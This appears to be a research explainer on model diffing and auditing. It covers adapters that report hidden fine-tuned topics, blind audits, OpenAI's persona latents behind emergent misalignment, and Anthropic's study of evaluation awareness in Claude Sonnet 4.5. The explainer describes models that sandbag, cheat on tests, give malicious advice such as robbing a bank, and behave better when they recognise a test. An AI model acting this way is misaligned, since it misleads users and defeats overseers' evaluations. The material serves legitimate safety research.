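An adapter trained for one task was almost useless for the other. On Qwen3-4B, the topic adapter scored 1.25 on the news models, and the news adapter scored 1.22 on the topic models. This is a serious limitation for an auditor who doesn't know what kind of change to expect. The topic adapter was also trained only on models with a hidden topic, so it may name one even when there is none.

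Goel and colleagues also trained DIT adapters to report the trigger (such as a prompt that begins with code 432) instead of the topic (such as basketball). These adapters got 0 out of 100 right on each of the five models, which is no better than guessing. The researchers suspect that triggers are inherently harder to find, because a model can name the topic by producing a version of its hidden behaviour, but to name the trigger it has to work backwards from the part of the network that detects it.

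In the conference version of their paper, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026) write that applying the method to real updates would require a much more varied set of training examples, and probably an adapter that can compare the fine-tuned model with the original, which the current adapter cannot do. It might also require training that lets the model reason before it answers. For small models, covering the kinds of change that a real update might contain is harder than producing the examples. The 4,660 weight changes for Qwen3-4B took about 38 hours to produce on one high-end GPU.

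### When looking inside the models helps

Kempf and colleagues compared two ways of reading answers. They used an SAE of the reader model's activations, so neither pipeline examined the internals of the models being compared. The result therefore provides little evidence about crosscoders or weight differences.

If a crosscoder latent shows only that the new model uses more tables, anyone could have learned this sooner by reading the model's answers. Methods that need the weights should therefore be compared with a language model that reads the answers to the same prompts and has a similar budget.

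People who study model internals mainly reply that chosen prompts can miss rare conditions. If a behaviour appears on 1 prompt in 100,000, a random set of 1,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of including an example. The DIT results support this reply, because 20 questions without the trigger revealed almost nothing on most of the models, while the weights revealed the topic. The Activation Difference Lens also gave an agent a large advantage over one that could only ask questions.

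But these successes involved narrow fine-tuning, and methods with access to internals can still depend on prompts. For example, a crosscoder can learn a latent only from text that activates that latent. Kempf and colleagues think internal access could plausibly have revealed the gender assumption, but they did not test this.

### Testing a proposed explanation

The same test can apply to any explanation, whether it came from an adapter, an agent or a person reading latents. It has four steps:

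1. Predict behaviour on new prompts. Before running the models, write down which prompts should produce a difference and which model should show the behaviour. Include prompts where the explanation implies no difference, and have a judge mark the answers without knowing which model wrote them.
2. Remove the located part from the fine-tuned model and add it to the base model. The described behaviour should disappear from the first and appear in the second. Do the same with random parts of similar size.
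3. Repeat the test on a control model, fine-tuned on the same prompts with ordinary answers. Then repeat both the fine-tuning and the search for the difference with another random seed.
4. Measure the total difference between the models, for example by KL divergence, before and after undoing the change that the explanation describes.

The first step needs prompts that were not used to form the explanation. If someone tests 40 false hypotheses and each has a 5% chance of passing, two will pass on average. The Google DeepMind team expects that using separate agents to propose and check hypotheses would reduce false positives.

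An experiment on OpenAI's alignment blog illustrates the second step. The researchers used latents to steer a misaligned model to be less misaligned, and a separate, aligned model to be more misaligned. They compared the effects with the typical range for random latents. The top 100 latents ranked by attribution included more with a clear effect than the top 100 ranked by how much their activation had changed.

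The third step separates the behaviour from other effects of fine-tuning, such as those that caused the false trigger detections described earlier. Repeating the search is also important because a crosscoder's latents can differ between runs on the same models.

In this invented example, the proposed explanation is "the updated model accepts a user's false claim if the user says they are an expert". A tester writes 1,000 new prompts that contain a false claim, 200 of them from users who say they are experts, and counts the prompts where the updated model accepts the claim but the base model doesn't.

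| Prompts | Only the updated model accepts the claim | No such difference | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| User claims to be an expert (difference predicted) | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| User does not (no difference predicted) | 80 | 720 | 800 |

The explanation is correct for 150 + 720 = 870 prompts, or 87%, but predicting no difference every time would be correct for 770. In the top row, the predicted difference did not appear for 50 prompts. These false positives are a quarter of all the predicted differences. The 80 false negatives in the bottom row suggest that the updated model also gives in to some people who don't claim to be experts.

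The share of differences that the explanation covers also depends on the mix of prompts. It covers 150 of the 230 differences in the test, or 65%. But if only 1% of real users claim to be experts, 10,000 real prompts of this kind would include 75 differences involving people who claim to be experts and 990 involving other people, so the explanation would cover only 7% of the differences.

Suppose the tester compares a control model with the base model on the 200 expert prompts, and only the control accepts the claim in 30 of them. Some of the 150 differences would then probably have appeared after any fine-tuning. Suppose also that removing the latent behind the explanation reduces the 150 differences to 60, while removing a random latent reduces them to 135. The latent is then responsible for some of the behaviour, but not all of it.

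Suppose that removing the latent lowers the average KL divergence between the two models from 0.40 to 0.30. The explanation may describe a real change, but three quarters of the measured difference remains, so it would be a mistake to approve the update based on this explanation alone.

### Blind audits

In the test above, the tester already has an explanation. A blind audit also tests whether people can find one, by giving them a model with a hidden property that only the organisers know. Marks and others ran the best-known such audit in 2025. Kocher and colleagues, describing that audit and a later version, report that the auditors had to uncover 52 hidden biases about what reward models prefer. Some teams failed even after tens of hours of work.

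That exercise did not test model diffing because, as Goel and colleagues note, the auditors were not allowed to use the original model. Diff Mining partly succeeded on a model with 52 such beliefs, which suggests that access to the original model would have helped the auditors, although the Diff Mining test was not blind.

In another exercise from 2025, auditors had to determine which of five models were sandbagging, or deliberately doing worse on a test than they could, and on which tests. Two of the models sandbagged and three were harmless decoys. Kocher and colleagues report that the auditors classified only one of the five correctly, so they misjudged at least two harmless models. Calling every model harmless would have given three correct answers. Exercises without decoys cannot reveal this kind of error, because they include no harmless models.

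The grading also affects what counts as a success. DIT's main score covers only the topic, while the Google DeepMind team gives separate marks for the behaviour and the condition that triggers it. Under the team's system, a DIT adapter that named every topic but no triggers would get half marks.

Results on model organisms probably overstate how well these methods would work on real updates. Each organism usually has one main secret, and Minder and colleagues found that narrow training leaves an unusually strong trace. In Kempf and colleagues' tests, average accuracy was over 87% on the two fine-tuned organisms but only 63% to 72% on the two Gemini versions. They attribute the lower accuracy to subtler or more context-dependent differences.

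Organisms can also be harder than real cases in one respect, because crude fine-tuning has side effects that distract from the planted behaviour. The fine-tuned Gemma gave short, unformatted answers, and both the pipelines and the agents reported this instead of the assumption about gender. A grader who counts only the planted behaviour would call these reports failures, although they describe the model correctly. The Google DeepMind team suggests using diffing tools while building an organism, to make it behave as much like the original model as possible apart from the planted behaviour.

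## Two differences followed from location to explanation

Jiralerspong and Bricken cite two studies as successes of model diffing. In one, OpenAI researchers investigated why a model trained on bad advice about one topic starts to behave maliciously in general. In the other, Anthropic compared an early and a final version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found signs that training had made the model treat test scenarios as fake. Both teams used an ordinary sparse autoencoder instead of a crosscoder. They ran two versions of a model on the same prompts and ranked the latents of one fixed dictionary by how much their average strength changed.

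### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and the model began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect after training models on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank. Models trained on correct advice or secure code did not become misaligned, so the misalignment came from the wrong answers.

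This is a good test for model diffing because the obvious description of the training, "gives bad car advice", doesn't predict the behaviour.

To locate the change, Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model. They then narrowed these down in three steps:

1. They measured each latent's average strength on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers, before and after fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 latents that increased most across nine misaligned models.
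2. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of these at the same strength, and kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment.
3. They adjusted the strength for each of the 40 so that at most 10% of answers became incoherent, and kept the ten with the strongest effect.

They number the latents by the size of the increase. On the final list of ten, the latent with the strongest effect is #10, and the other nine rank between 31 and 573. Someone who read only the ten latents that increased most would therefore have found only one of the latents on the list.

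The steering results are causal evidence. Adding any of the ten latents made the original model misaligned, and subtracting them made the misaligned models less misaligned. Subtraction is the stronger test because the team picked the ten from 1,000 candidates for their effect when added, so selection explains part of how strong that effect looks.

A further experiment helps to explain why training strengthened latent #10. When the team added the latent's direction to the original model, without fine-tuning, the loss fell on all the datasets of incorrect advice and rose on almost all the datasets of correct advice. Activating this latent is therefore one way to improve the model's predictions of incorrect advice.

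The team named the latent "toxic persona" after reading examples that activate it. In web text, it is most active on quotes from morally dubious characters, and in chats, on jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get a model to break its rules. The logit lens gives words such as "killing" and "executions". The team also tested this interpretation on 15,000 jailbreaks and 15,000 harmless prompts. When a jailbreak that asks the model to play a rule-breaking character is compared with a harmless prompt, the latent's peak strength is higher on the jailbreak about 96% of the time. When the same kind of jailbreak is compared with one that doesn't involve a character, its peak strength is higher on the first 93% of the time. This is good evidence that the latent responds to such characters in prompts. Some other latents have much vaguer labels, such as "misc. fiction/narration" for #401.

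Wang and colleagues infer that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of people in pre-training, including malicious ones. They think fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the malicious characters because they are likely to give such advice, but these characters are also likely to do other bad things. Some support comes from reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. When the team rewarded these models for wrong answers, the models sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy" persona. But no experiment traced the steps from a prompt through the latent to a malicious answer, so this explanation remains an interpretation.

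The team also tried to reverse the change by fine-tuning the insecure-code model again, for 35 steps of four examples each. Training on secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%, and training on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. Latent #10 weakened as the score fell, but this is only a correlation, since the new training could change other parts of the model too. Some of the original change remained after the health advice, as the latent was still above its original level and the model wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

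### What the persona latents leave out

Latent #10 can be active in a model that shows no misalignment on the 44 prompts. It became noticeably stronger when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. The latent was also stronger in a model trained to cheat on programming tests, which again scored zero but was more deceptive in other evaluations. The latent could therefore serve as an early warning, but an auditor can't infer from an active latent that the model will give malicious answers.

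No single latent accounts for everything the misaligned models do. Steering with #10 increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while steering with a latent for sarcasm did increase factual errors. None of the latents reproduced the mix of behaviours in any fine-tuned model. GPT-4o fine-tuned on ordinary human-written answers gave some misaligned answers as it became incoherent, but #10 was not very active. Wang and colleagues think this misalignment probably has a different cause.

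OpenAI's follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (December 2025), describes a part of the change that the first study missed. It applies the same method to the latents that weakened most. The one that weakened the most is active on explanatory text and strongest on the formatting token that starts the assistant's answer. Strengthening it again brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model, with less than 1% of answers incoherent. But subtracting many of the best latents of this kind from the original model did little to make it misaligned. OpenAI concludes that the persona latents drive the bad behaviour and the assistant latents protect against it. An explanation that mentions only the malicious characters is therefore incomplete.

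Other work supports a common internal cause but casts doubt on how much depends on particular latents. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study in which separately trained misaligned models converged on nearly the same direction. It also cites Ustaomeroglu and Qu, who tried to prevent misalignment by penalising the relevant latents during fine-tuning. By the second pass over the data, the model had become misaligned despite the penalty, so the latents may be the easiest route to misalignment but not the only one. Projecting the relevant directions out completely worked better, and the effect lasted through a second pass.

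Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was a fairly easy case. They already knew the behaviour, could measure it with a fixed set of prompts, and compared models before and after a short, narrow fine-tuning. They also tried ranking latents on the fine-tuning data instead of the 44 prompts, and the four most important latents still ranked between 45th and 73rd. Ranking this way would help an auditor who didn't know what behaviour to look for, but the auditor would still need a test for that behaviour to choose among the candidates by steering.

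### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in real use, making the results misleading. This is a particular concern for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which often writes that a scenario looks like a test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model describes what the company believes was the first audit of a frontier model's internals before release.

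Anthropic compared the final model with an early snapshot from post-training, the stage that turns a pre-trained model into an assistant. It trained a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of one snapshot and checked that the autoencoder worked about equally well on other snapshots. It then looked for the latents whose average activation had increased most on several sets of prompts.

Four latents that increased on the misalignment tests seemed relevant to evaluation awareness. Anthropic labelled them "fake or suspicious content", "fictional content and entities", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety". The first increased more than any other latent on the honeypots, which are invented scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave. Anthropic measured latents only on the honeypot prompts, so the increase could not come from the model writing "this is a test" in its answer.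 The latents hardly changed on ordinary documents, and the largest changes on ordinary chat questions mostly concerned chat formatting.

Choosing these four latents still involved judgement, because the ten that increased most on the honeypots also included latents for word fragments, JavaScript code and the colons in a data format. A latent that responds to fabricated terms and fraud also does not necessarily represent the thought "I am being tested".

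Another method gave some support to this interpretation. Anthropic amplified the difference in logits between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4. The amplified model said more often that a honeypot was a test, and often said so earlier in its answer.

### Suppressing the signs of a test

Anthropic next steered the final model away from 14 directions: the four latents, six others with related meanings (such as living in a simulation), and four differences between paired prompts (such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario"). The table shows the results on three sets of prompts.

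| Scenarios | Unsteered model mentions a test | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0 | 0 to 8–9%, depending on the direction |
| Sabotaging research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0 | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0 | 0 |

On the honeypots, steering with any of the 14 directions made the model mention a test less often, but only some of them led to misaligned actions. Steering away from ten random latents with the same strength had a smaller effect on these mentions and never caused a misaligned action. An arbitrary disturbance of that size would therefore probably not have had the same effects. This control is less convincing for the four directions from pairs of prompts, because Anthropic did not scale them to the same length as the latents.

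In one scenario, the unsteered model refused to delete incriminating files and said nothing about a test. When Anthropic suppressed the direction for "testing" as opposed to "having a conversation", the model deleted the files. This suggests the model may have recognised the test without mentioning it. But the steered model didn't discuss whether deleting the files was right, and Anthropic notes that the steering may simply have damaged its reasoning.

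Even a clean steering result would not show how much the latents affect the model's behavior without steering. To test this, Anthropic collected 1,000 honeypot answers from the early snapshot. It used the early snapshot because the final model gave too few answers that didn't mention a test. Among the answers that didn't mention one, the four latents predicted which were misaligned only slightly better than chance. They therefore explain only a small part of why the model behaves well in some answers and badly in others.

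### What Anthropic concluded

Anthropic concludes that evaluation awareness explains some, but not all, of the model's improvement on these tests. With the directions suppressed, Claude Sonnet 4.5 still took misaligned actions less often than Claude Sonnet 4, which did so in about 11% of honeypots and over 40% of the research scenarios. The early snapshot was more sensitive to the same steering and sometimes did worse than Claude Sonnet 4, so later training seems to have improved the model in other ways too. Latents for "mystical", often harmful AI personas and for jailbreaks about misaligned AIs had also weakened, which Anthropic sees as a sign of real improvement. Wang and colleagues found roughly the reverse after bad training.

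Anthropic does not conclude that the model was trying to deceive its testers. The changes included no latents for deception or secrecy, although Anthropic says this does not rule deception out. The steered model mostly went along with harmful instructions and did not pursue harmful goals of its own. Anthropic suspects that recognising a test just reminds the model of its ethical principles. It also thinks the model could probably already recognise tests early in post-training, and that this recognition then became more prominent.

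These are inferences, and Anthropic says it does not yet understand the mechanism. It acknowledges that a direction could combine evaluation awareness with a tendency to behave well, in which case suppressing it would affect both. Alternatively, suppressing "fake or suspicious content" might make the model less suspicious in general, and so more willing to follow a harmful instruction whether or not it suspects a test. In longer simulated conversations, suppressing the direction for "fictional" as opposed to "real" also increased several kinds of bad behaviour. This is some evidence against the second explanation, because the prompts used to derive that direction don't mention fraud or suspicion.

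A later Anthropic system card continues this work, with sections on suppressing evaluation awareness, estimating how much of it goes unmentioned, and comparing models' internals. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions tests significantly more often than earlier models did, and that its internal representations can largely distinguish tests from real use. The effects on behaviour have so far been modest. The numbers for Claude Sonnet 4.5 may therefore not apply to its successors.

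### The two cases compared

Both studies list the latents that changed and also show that intervening on them changes the behaviour in the predicted direction. On Shi and colleagues' scale for claims about features, this is evidence that the models use the latents. Explaining the mechanism would also require tracing how the prompt activates the latents and how later layers turn them into an answer, which neither study does.

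| | Emergent misalignment | Evaluation awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Difference located | Ten latents in GPT-4o's middle layer that strengthen after bad training, and others that weaken | Four latents in Claude Sonnet 4.5's middle layer that strengthen on misalignment tests during post-training |
| Description offered | Bad training strengthens malicious characters and weakens the helpful assistant | The model increasingly treats test scenarios as fake, which makes it behave better in them |
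| Test passed | Adding the persona latents causes misalignment, and subtracting them reduces it | Suppressing some of the directions causes misaligned actions, while suppressing random latents does not |
| Part left unexplained | How the latents combine to produce each model's mix of behaviours, and how models get around a penalty on them | Why only some directions and scenarios show an effect, and most of the variation between answers |
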